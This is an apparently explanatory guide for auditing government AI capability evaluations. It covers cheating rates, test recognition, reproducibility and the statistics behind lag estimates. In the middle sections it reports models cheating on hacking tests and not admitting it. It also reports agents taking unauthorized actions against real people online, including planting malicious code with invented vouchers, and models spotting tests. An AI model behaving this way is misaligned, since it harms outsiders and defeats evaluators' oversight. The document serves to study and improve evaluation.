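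CAISI ran the capability tests with the filters around Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 switched off. The models could still refuse, because CAISI did not change their training. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 captured 21% of the available flags, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. Refusals probably did not lower GLM-5.2's score, because it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. The scores are a reasonable guide to which country has the stronger models. However, they overstate the American lead in what criminals can use today, because criminals can download GLM-5.2 but normally get the American models with their filters on.

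On the private software test PortBench and on a set of capture-the-flag challenges, CAISI gave every model the same budget of a million "weighted" tokens, counting each token the model writes as one and each token it reads as a fraction of one. An equal budget can penalize a model that needs to write more to reach the same answer. This matters to a dispute with Z.ai, which places GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai cannot easily blame the token limit, because its own claim was about performance at "similar token consumption", but it also cannot rerun the private test. CAISI also acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, tools and token limits.

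The assessment's cover is dated 8 July, but the text gives Z.ai's stock market value as of 17 July. Either somebody edited the text after 8 July or the cover date is wrong. The figure has no bearing on the tests, but an auditor should ask for the earlier versions.

### Cheating

A model can also get a high score without having the ability being tested. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports cheating in its capture-the-flag tests. AISI counted a model as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the task to get the flag, whether or not it meant to deceive. Some models searched the internet for solutions, some attacked machines that were not the target, and some probed the testing software for the answer.

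Every model cheated or tried to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Test runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures are minimums because the AI model AISI used to look for cheating may have missed some. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks much of the difference in how often models cheat comes from how developers train them.

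Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. When AISI asked, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI therefore has staff read transcripts before it publishes a capability result. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of its published scores came from cheating. An auditor could test this claim by having experts who have not seen AISI's verdicts review a sample of the successful runs.

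How the evaluator scores a run in which it catches the model cheating also matters. If it marks the run as a failure, it may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. If it drops the run, the remaining runs may be unusually easy ones. The fairest remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, but the evaluator may not have time to do that before a release. Cheating badly disrupted the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent American evaluator.

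### Tests that reached real people

A week after AISI published its findings on cheating, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and found that AI agents had been acting against real people and organizations on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in early August, says that the institute had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, using two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17. Mythos 5 therefore took unauthorized actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, a much higher rate than the 10 in 122 for all models combined.

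In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. The agents' actions began on 25 July. The alarm came on 28 July, and AISI stopped everything within an hour. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. Agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions, though nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone.

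AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved. It had some warning from an earlier test, which its July article on cheating describes. A mistake had made that test impossible to solve, and a model used an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's own systems. AISI then tightened its security, but not enough to prevent the second incident.

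The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had put no limits on the agents' network access. Given that the filters were also off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". AISI says, however, that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Companies have made similar mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in tests built by an outside partner where Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

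AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an agent, and checks that the agent can solve each task in the intended way. It is also searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour. An auditor should ask how many runs that search covers. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported this number for its own earlier search, which covered 141,006 runs that might have had internet access.

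The incident is evidence of poor control over a test, but AISI's disclosure of it is evidence of honesty. Marking AISI down for the disclosure would encourage other evaluators to keep quiet, and an evaluator that reports no incidents may not have looked for any. AISI found the problem itself, published within about ten days, told the affected people it could reach, and arranged for METR to review the case. But it was also lucky that an agent used an anonymity network, which set off the alarm. An agent on an ordinary connection might have carried on for longer.

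The incident also raises doubts about the scores. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent, and some models may have had help that others lacked. But the faulty prompts could have made models look less capable. An auditor should ask whether AISI threw out the scores from those runs and whether any published result came from the same set-up.

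### Models that recognize a test

AISI then tested whether other models would behave the same way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, gave eight models 100 simulated cyber challenges in which another AI model simulated the internet's responses, so nothing the agents did could reach anyone. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did.

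This looks like rapid progress by Anthropic, but the newer models also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognizing tests. They had the opposite problem with GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of its runs that the responses from its tools were fake. It may therefore have attacked partly because it thought there was nobody to harm.

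AISI had encountered a milder form of this problem in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published in April 2026. Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but staff reviewed them and judged them all false alarms.

The models varied widely in how often they mentioned that they might be in a test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but that result means little because AISI could not see the model's reasoning.

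Souly and colleagues also tested how realistic their simulation was. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one from the simulation and one from AISI's own everyday use of a coding assistant, and asked which was the test. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Models found it much easier to pick out the test in the sabotage scenarios because few real users ask for help with such sensitive work, a problem that more realistic simulated tools would not fix.

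AISI's measured rate of test recognition also depends on how it counted conversations. The AI model running the simulation could rewind a conversation and try again, and often did so when the tested model refused or mentioned a test. Counting only the final version of each conversation therefore gives a lower rate than counting every version. AISI reports which method it used, as every evaluator should.

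A model can also distort a capability test by recognizing it and deliberately doing badly. An evaluator can find out whether it would notice this by running trials on models with planted weaknesses. The International Network advises evaluators to publish how often models mention being tested, but warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. A better check is to remove clues that the model is being tested, such as an evaluator's name in a file, and run the test again. Those clues can be hard to find. When AISI put an open-source agent in one of its closed test environments, the agent worked out the institute's name and who was operating it.

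### The records to ask for

An auditor can use the network's guidance as a checklist. AISI and CAISI both belong to the network, so they would find it hard to call the guidance unreasonable. It covers automatically marked tests and says that many of its practices also suit tests of agents. It builds on NIST AI 800-2 and refers readers to that document for difficulties specific to agents, such as the design of their tools and closed environments. NIST is CAISI's parent body, so an auditor can fairly ask CAISI to explain any departure from NIST AI 800-2.

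The table compares the records an auditor needs with what CAISI published about GLM-5.2.

| Record | What it would show | Public for GLM-5.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, host, prompts, token limits, safeguards and test code | Whether each model got suitable help | Mostly, but not the exact version of the test code |
| Settings that staff tried and dropped | Whether they tuned one model more than another | Only the effect of the maths prompt |
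| Full transcripts | Cheating, refusals and signs that the model recognized the test | No |
| The AI grader's own logs | Whether it marked answers correctly | No |
| Failed runs, and labels separating trial runs from final ones | Whether failures came from the model or the set-up | No |
| Network traffic | Whether an agent acted outside the test | No |

The network recommends keeping all of these except the last. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* adds network traffic to the list, which would have mattered most in AISI's July incident.

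Transcripts are the most sensitive item because they can contain working attacks, but AISI has already shared some with outsiders. For the investigation of Mythos 5, a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic read the complete transcripts, a larger group read versions with the sensitive parts removed, and AISI agreed to give METR access. An auditor could ask for the same terms.

An auditor with limited time should start with the failed runs, because evaluators have less reason to examine them closely than surprising successes. The auditor picks 60 failed runs at random, and an expert decides whether each failed because the model lacked the ability, refused or ran out of tokens, or because of a fault in the test. If at least 5% of all failures came from faults in the test, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

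## Rechecking the statistics behind a published finding

Even if every run was sound, the published conclusion depends on many statistical choices that staff make in analysing the raw results. An auditor can retrace many of them with the published tables and a calculator. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, is a good case to practise on. CAISI (2026) reported on 1 May that the model's capabilities "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months", and critics soon disputed the method.

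The length of the American lead in AI matters to policy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire attributed a lead of about seven months partly to American limits on China's computing power, and argued for closing the loopholes in those limits.

### From answers to ability scores

CAISI tested DeepSeek on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with the simplest form of item response theory, the one-parameter logistic model:

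p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the probability that a model solves a question, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and δ (delta) is the question's difficulty. The logistic function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The software takes a grid of which models solved which questions and estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results. Because it estimates both together, it can compare models that did not all take the same tests.

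GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and DeepSeek 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by 10^(460/400), or about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on one that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time.

Each score has a 95% confidence interval. If CAISI repeated the whole study many times and its assumptions were right, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. DeepSeek scores 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scores 749 ± 46, so DeepSeek leads by 51 points. If the two errors are independent, the margin on that gap is √(28² + 46²), or about 54. The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from −3 to 105. Because it includes zero, the order of the two models is uncertain.

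The errors are probably not quite independent, because the two models answered many of the same questions. A correlation of 0.25 would cut the margin to about 47, just enough to put DeepSeek ahead. CAISI could calculate the correlation from its data but has not published it. In the benchmark table, DeepSeek also matched or beat GPT-5.4 mini on all eight tests with scores for both models. The order matters because CAISI used GPT-5.4 mini as the "similar" American model in its price comparison, which found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven tests.

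### From ability scores to months

To convert a gap in ability scores into months, an analyst finds when American models reached DeepSeek's current ability. CAISI found that DeepSeek performs about as well as GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew a straight trend line through each country's frontier models and found that the American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. In its July report on GLM-5.2, which explained the lines more fully, CAISI defined a frontier model as one with a higher ability score than any earlier model from the same country. The lines start with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason at length before answering.

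CAISI added confidence bands around the trend lines in July, but neither report gives an interval for the lag itself. An auditor can make a rough estimate. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in the eight months to GPT-5.5, or about 58 points a month. At that pace, DeepSeek's 28-point margin of error equals about half a month of lag. Most of the uncertainty in the lag therefore comes from the choice of tests and method rather than from random error in DeepSeek's score.

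CAISI could calculate a proper interval with a bootstrap. It would draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then refit the abilities, redraw both lines and read off the lag. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the lags would be the interval. Resampling whole benchmarks instead of questions would show how much the choice of benchmarks affects the lag.

The estimated lag also depends on how it is defined. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) goes through the options for Kimi K3. An analyst can measure the lag from the nearest American model below the Chinese one, from the nearest one above it, or from trend lines. The analyst can also estimate how long China will need to reach today's frontier.

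| Measure of Kimi K3's lag | Artificial Analysis Index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| From the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| From trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

The Artificial Analysis Index is a weighted average, with 58% of the weight on agent tasks and short coding problems. The Epoch index, like CAISI's, uses item response theory. Kimi K3's score on the Epoch index was preliminary, and scaling01 calculated it from the few results then available. On the same index, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview about 11 months after that model's release. All these numbers describe the same model in the same month, so a lag means little unless the evaluator also says which index it used and how it defined the lag.

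### The choices that produced the gap

CAISI gave each domain a fifth of the weight and split that share equally among the domain's benchmarks. Cyber and abstract reasoning had one current benchmark each, so CTF-Archive-Diamond (a set of hacking challenges) and ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) each counted for a fifth of DeepSeek's result. Mathematics had three, so each counted for a fifteenth.

The one-parameter model ranks AI models that take the same questions by their weighted average scores, regardless of which questions they got right. An outsider can therefore see where a gap between two models comes from without the raw data. The table compares DeepSeek with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 999 points.

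| Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Lead of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 32% | 46% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 59% | 69.5% | 10.5 |
| Natural sciences | 82% | 81.5% | −0.5 |
| Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 17 |
| Mathematics | 96.3% | 93.7% | −2.7 |
| Average | 63.1% | 70.7% | 7.7 |

The last column uses unrounded averages. The table only approximates CAISI's full calculation, which covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models, but it supports the main criticism. Brand and Lambert (2026) argued in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, that three tests explain the large gap in ability scores: CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench (CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages). ARC-AGI-2 contributes 3.4 points to the lead of Opus 4.6, CTF-Archive-Diamond 2.8 and PortBench 1.6. Together they contribute 7.8 points, and small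 differences on the other six tests nearly cancel out, leaving a lead of 7.7.

The gap could still be real. All four models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 90% on every mathematics test, so those tests could not show a large difference. ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench also use non-public questions, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. Opus 4.6 stays ahead by between 5.3 and 10.3 points whichever single domain an auditor drops. The ranking is robust, but the size of the gap, and so the number of months, depends heavily on three tests.

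DeepSeek's result on CTF-Archive-Diamond is the weakest of the three. CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges and used its statistical model to estimate the score of 32% for the full set. It did not say how many challenges it ran, and its July table gives a standard error for every other model's score on this test but not for DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek tried 50 challenges, the standard error would be about 6.6 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the true score could be 13 points higher, which would cut the lead of Opus 4.6 from 7.7 points to 5.1. An auditor should also ask whether CAISI entered its own estimates into the final calculation as if they were results. Item response theory handles missing answers well, but treating estimates as results would make the score look more certain than it was.

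Recomputing the standard errors takes a few minutes. For a score of p on n questions, each tried once, the usual formula is √(p(1 − p)/n). On the 285 hacking challenges, it gives 2.9 points for GLM-5.2, as CAISI reported. On the 489 problems of SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, it gives 2.0 points for DeepSeek, but CAISI reported 2.8. A standard error of 2.8 points would fit about 250 problems, so CAISI may have run DeepSeek on only half the test, or it may have made a mistake. The discrepancy is too small to change the lag much, but it is a reason to ask for the list of runs.

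The one-parameter model also assumes that all questions discriminate equally, meaning that a given rise in ability improves the odds of success by the same factor on every question. Real tests differ. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an index that gives each benchmark its own slope, α:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

WeirdML and the original ARC-AGI are equally difficult on the scale used for both model capability and benchmark difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so scores on it rise faster as capability increases around that difficulty. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability scores when slopes differ between questions. If the tests on which DeepSeek did badly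 have steep slopes, some of its 460-point deficit may come from CAISI's assumption that they don't.

CAISI says it chose the one-parameter model for its simplicity and strong predictive performance, but it did not publish the comparison. There is a good argument for simplicity. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard tools of item response theory come from human exams, whereas AI benchmarks have far fewer test-takers, far more questions, and abilities that may bunch together. With 35 models, CAISI could not reliably estimate a separate slope for each of its many questions. But it could estimate one slope per benchmark, as Epoch AI does, and report whether the lag changes.

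To do these checks properly, an auditor needs the full grid of how each model did on each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) explains how analysts can use such data to find faulty questions and to test whether a benchmark measures one coherent ability. The second check matters for DeepSeek, which is level with Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but far behind it in hacking and puzzles. A single ability score averages these differences away. CAISI could release the grid for its private tests too, identifying each question only by a number.

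### CAISI's defence and the rival estimates

The strongest point in CAISI's favour is its statement that it "pre-committed" to its overall set of benchmarks and did not choose them by their results. If so, nobody at CAISI added or dropped a test to make DeepSeek look worse. An auditor can check this by asking for a dated list from before the first DeepSeek run. The statement does not cover the weights, the one-parameter model, the starting point of the trend lines, the choice of hacking challenges to run, or the chart in which CAISI contrasts the two sides' evidence. One half of that chart shows tests that DeepSeek chose to report, and the other half shows tests from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models", so both halves are selective. The ability score, however, uses the full suite.

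CAISI also changed the suite soon afterwards. By July it had dropped ARC-AGI-2, and with it the abstract reasoning domain, and added ExploitBench, without explaining why. In the rough calculation above, leaving out abstract reasoning shrinks Opus 4.6's lead more than leaving out any other domain does. Replacing tests can also stretch or compress a scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared two versions of METR's time-horizon test, which estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time. Among seven models with scores on both, a twofold difference on the old version became about 2.3-fold on the new one. CAISI should therefore publish the lag on both the old and the new suite whenever it changes the tests.

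Brand and Lambert also object to CAISI's simple set-up, which gave every model the same basic agent software and a fixed token budget. Developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding tools. CAISI answers that equal conditions make the scores comparable. That is true, but the scores only measure performance in CAISI's set-up, and better tools might help one model more than another. Brand thinks the gap between open and closed models is smaller than the benchmark scores indicate, while Lambert thinks it is larger.

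CAISI interprets DeepSeek's own benchmark results as putting V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), places the model slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and estimates that it trails the frontier by about three to six months. CAISI's estimate of eight months therefore differs from DeepSeek's by about two to five months, rather than six.

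Other estimates fall in the same region:

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | The same model and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
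| Brand and Lambert, using Epoch AI's index | Open and closed models since DeepSeek R1 | Roughly 3 to 7 months |

How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast the frontier was moving at the time. Epoch AI's four-month figure came from an average gap of 8 points on its index. That is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart.

Some estimates are in percentages, not months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A percentage gap can shrink just because the test has become easy. Under CAISI's formula, a difference in ability that produces scores of 80% and 90% on questions of one difficulty produces scores of 97% and 98.6% on much easier ones. The estimates also keep changing. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions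 are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

The rough agreement in the table is less reassuring than it looks, because three of the five rows use one organization's index, which shares some tests with CAISI's suite. Costa makes a similar point about METR, whose results made up 73% of the quantitative evidence in the audit. Repeated measurements by one programme are not independent replications. On the published evidence, DeepSeek V4 trailed the best American models by several months in April 2026. Eight months is a fair result for CAISI's suite, but it is near the top of the plausible range, which CAISI should have reported.

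### These questions, or all questions like them

The width of an error bar depends on what the evaluator is trying to estimate. In February 2026, three months before the DeepSeek finding, CAISI and another part of NIST published guidance on this (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in the test.

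Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 30. The score is 70% every time the evaluator repeats the test, so benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty. But the model might have solved 63 or 76 of a different 100 questions from the same source. The 95% interval for generalized accuracy is about 61% to 79%, and repeating the same 100 questions doesn't narrow it.

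Most models are less consistent than this, so both kinds of variation matter. Let n be the number of questions and k the number of attempts at each. Let B be the variance between questions, which is large when some are much harder for the model than others. Let W be the variance within questions, which is large when the model often gets different results on the same question. The standard errors are:

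Benchmark accuracy: √(W / nk)

Generalized accuracy: √(B / n + W / nk)

More attempts shrink only the terms with k in them. With 100 questions, an average score of 70%, B = 0.15 and W = 0.06, the 95% margins in percentage points are:

| | 1 attempt per question | 10 attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 questions | ± 4.8 | ± 1.5 |
| All such questions | ± 9.0 | ± 7.7 |

An evaluator can narrow its error bars by repeating a small test many times. These error bars are valid if readers care only about those questions, but a claim about a model's general ability needs wider ones that also account for the small number of questions.

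CAISI may have understated the standard errors of its own mathematics scores by treating repeated attempts at a question as separate questions. The OTIS-AIME test has 30 questions, and the July table gives DeepSeek 97.1% with a standard error of 1.2 points. CAISI does not say how many attempts it made, but both numbers fit seven attempts at each question, with 204 right answers out of 210, if CAISI treated the answers as 210 separate questions. The other models' scores on this test follow the same pattern. If DeepSeek tended to fail the same question each time, the standard error could be as high as 3 points when the score is used to estimate performance on questions of this kind in general. An auditor should ask CAISI whether it calculated the errors this way, both for these scores and when estimating the ability scores.

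Keller and colleagues also recommend the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the two kinds of variation together and is closely related to item response theory. They tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it requires extra assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, adds that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider set. NIST asks evaluators to state which accuracy they mean. CAISI did not do so in the DeepSeek report, although it had helped write the guidance.

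Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like the ones in the test, so it leaves out the uncertainty from CAISI's choice of benchmarks and domains. An auditor can roughly estimate the effect of the choice of domains by treating the five domain gaps between DeepSeek and Opus 4.6 as a random sample from all possible domains. The average lead of 7.7 points then has a margin of about ± 11, so it could be zero. This doesn't prove that the models are equal, because CAISI did not pick its domains at random and five is very few. But it does show how little of the uncertainty from the choice of domains is included in the ± 28 beside DeepSeek's ability score.

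### What zero successes prove

Many reassuring findings depend on a model never having succeeded. If a model has a chance p of succeeding at each attempt, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 failures, the success rate could still be as high as 10% (9.5% by the exact formula), and after 300 it could be as high as 1%.

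Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. Someone who made 300 attempts at a 1% success rate would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

In the joint test of Kimi K3, the model failed to run arbitrary code in any of 41 tasks. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its success rate at about 7%. The same model got through the simulated company network in one of ten attempts, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.3% to 45%. CAISI could fairly report that the model had succeeded, but ten attempts give little idea of how often it would succeed.

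The 3/n rule works only if the attempts are independent, and the 41 tasks may not be, because they all involve flaws in a single program, the V8 engine. Kimi K3 would fail all 41 for the same reason if it lacked one skill that every V8 attack needs, or if one tool in the test was broken. The result would then be closer to one failure than to 41, and it would be weak evidence about attacks on other software.

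Repeated attempts at the same task raise a similar problem. Suppose an evaluator reports 300 failures from ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. If the model either always or never solves a given task, the repeats add no information, and the model could still solve 10% of such tasks. In less extreme cases, an auditor can make a rough correction: n total attempts, with m per task and a correlation of ρ between attempts at the same task, count as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent attempts. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 attempts count as about 55, and the upper bound on the success rate is about 5.5% instead of 1%.

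Statisticians call it overdispersion when results vary more between tasks than they would if all attempts were independent. The beta-binomial model allows for this by giving each task its own success rate. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports that researchers have used it to estimate from a few trials how often an AI model would succeed at least once in many. The method needs some successes to work well. If there are none, the evaluator can't tell from the data how much success rates differ between tasks, and has to get that information from similar models or tests. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of different tasks as well as the number of attempts, and use the number of tasks as n in the 3/n rule unless the evaluator can show that repeated attempts were independent.

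## Reproducing a result when the tests are secret

An auditor can catch a wrong margin of error with a calculator, but someone has to reproduce the evaluator's totals to find out whether they are right. People use "reproduce" for at least four different checks, which catch different mistakes and need different access.

### Four levels of reproduction

There are four ways to check the finding that Kimi K3 got through the simulated company network once in ten attempts. An auditor could read the ten transcripts and recount the completed steps. The auditor could also give the same model ten more attempts with the same software and settings. A new team could use the same network but write its own prompts, tools and scoring. Or somebody could build a different network and see whether the model can attack that one too.

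| Level | Errors it can expose | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute from the same data | Wrong sums, wrongly scored answers, missing runs, unsuitable statistics | Scores and transcripts for every run, and the analysis code |
| Rerun the same test | Lucky or unlucky runs, settings missing from the report | The test, its software and the same version of the model |
| Repeat with a new team | Bugs in the first team's software, results that depend on its prompts | The tasks and the model, but not the first team's code |
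| Repeat with new tasks | Leaked questions, faulty tasks, conclusions too broad for the test | The model and a precise definition of the ability |

A rerun repeats any mistake built into the test. If one machine in the simulated network is broken in a way that no attack can get past, every model will get stuck there every time. A new team might notice the fault while building its own tools, and a different network probably wouldn't have it.

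Testing the model on new tasks requires no access to the secret test, so it is often the only check open to outsiders. If the results differ from the evaluator's, the difference is hard to interpret, because the new tasks may be harder.

Both teams should agree beforehand on what counts as the same result. If Kimi K3 succeeds at a task 10% of the time, a second team could easily see it fail ten times in a row, which would not refute the first team's result.

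### Why outsiders can't just rerun the test

Publishing a test can spoil it, because the questions may end up in models' training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined. Even a private test can leak, because questions sent through a developer's ordinary service reach the developer as plain text. The developer may promise not to keep them, but the evaluator can't easily verify that it hasn't. A partial remedy, described in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), is to keep only the answers private.

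Some tests are also dangerous to publish because they contain working attacks or advice on making weapons. This danger may remain after the evaluator stops using a test, unlike the risk of spoiling the test. An auditor should therefore ask why each test is secret, and press the evaluator to publish retired tests that were secret only to keep them out of training data.

The model may change too. A developer can update or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and an updated model may keep the same name, as happened with the two versions of Mythos Preview. A rerun then tests a different model. Developers could prevent this by keeping the exact version tested for an agreed period. Open-weight models don't have this problem, since anyone can keep a copy.

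CAISI gets early access to American models through voluntary agreements. According to NIST, CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Outside teams are not parties to these agreements, so they would need permission from both the evaluator and the developer to rerun a secret test on an unreleased model.

### The Six Cities dispute

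Public health researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s with studies of deaths from air pollution. In 1993, Dockery and colleagues at Harvard published the Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. The death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. Two years later, Pope and colleagues reported a 17% difference among 552,138 adults whom the American Cancer Society had followed in 154 cities.

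In 1997, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on these studies when it set new national limits on fine particles, which are at most 2.5 micrometres across. Industry, members of Congress and some scientists demanded the raw data, and some argued that data collected with federal money should be public. But the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society then asked the Health Effects Institute to organize an independent reanalysis. The institute gets about half its money from the EPA and half from vehicle and engine makers, so neither the regulator nor the car industry could easily accuse it of working for the other.

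The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) explains how the institute chose the reanalysis team. Its board appointed a panel of nine experts, led by a former director of the National Cancer Institute. The board did not consider anyone who had worked on either study, but it did not automatically exclude people who had taken a public position on the new limits. The panel then invited applications, and thirteen teams replied. It judged their expertise, then checked the best candidates for conflicts of interest, such as close work with the original researchers or a part in writing the EPA's review of the science. It picked a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

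Krewski's team got complete access to the original data under a written agreement. It had to work in a secure computing facility, get the original researchers' consent before showing the data to anyone else, and return or destroy its copies at the end. The original researchers answered technical questions and could publish comments on the report, but took no part in the analysis. The institute presented the plan for public comment in April 1998, and a separate group of auditors compared a sample of the data with the original records.

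The team reproduced both results almost exactly. It calculated a relative risk of death of 1.28 for the Six Cities study and 1.18 for the American Cancer Society study, and the original researchers had reported 1.26 and 1.17. (A relative risk of 1.26 means a death rate 26% higher.) The auditors found a few errors in how the researchers had coded or included participants, but correcting them made no material difference.

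The team then tried other ways of analysing the data. When it allowed for the fall in particle levels during the Six Cities study, the association with deaths became much weaker but remained statistically significant. In the larger study, the association also weakened when the team included sulfur dioxide or allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be to blame. The institute's reviewers added that no single study of this kind can prove that pollution causes deaths.

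Recomputing a study can't show whether its cities were typical, so the evidence on that came from comparing the two studies. For an increase of 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre, the death rate rose by about 13% in the Six Cities study and about 7% in the larger one. The larger study confirmed that deaths rose with pollution, but found an effect about half the size. It was not fully independent, because three of its authors had also worked on the Six Cities study.

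### Should governments rely on data the public can't see?

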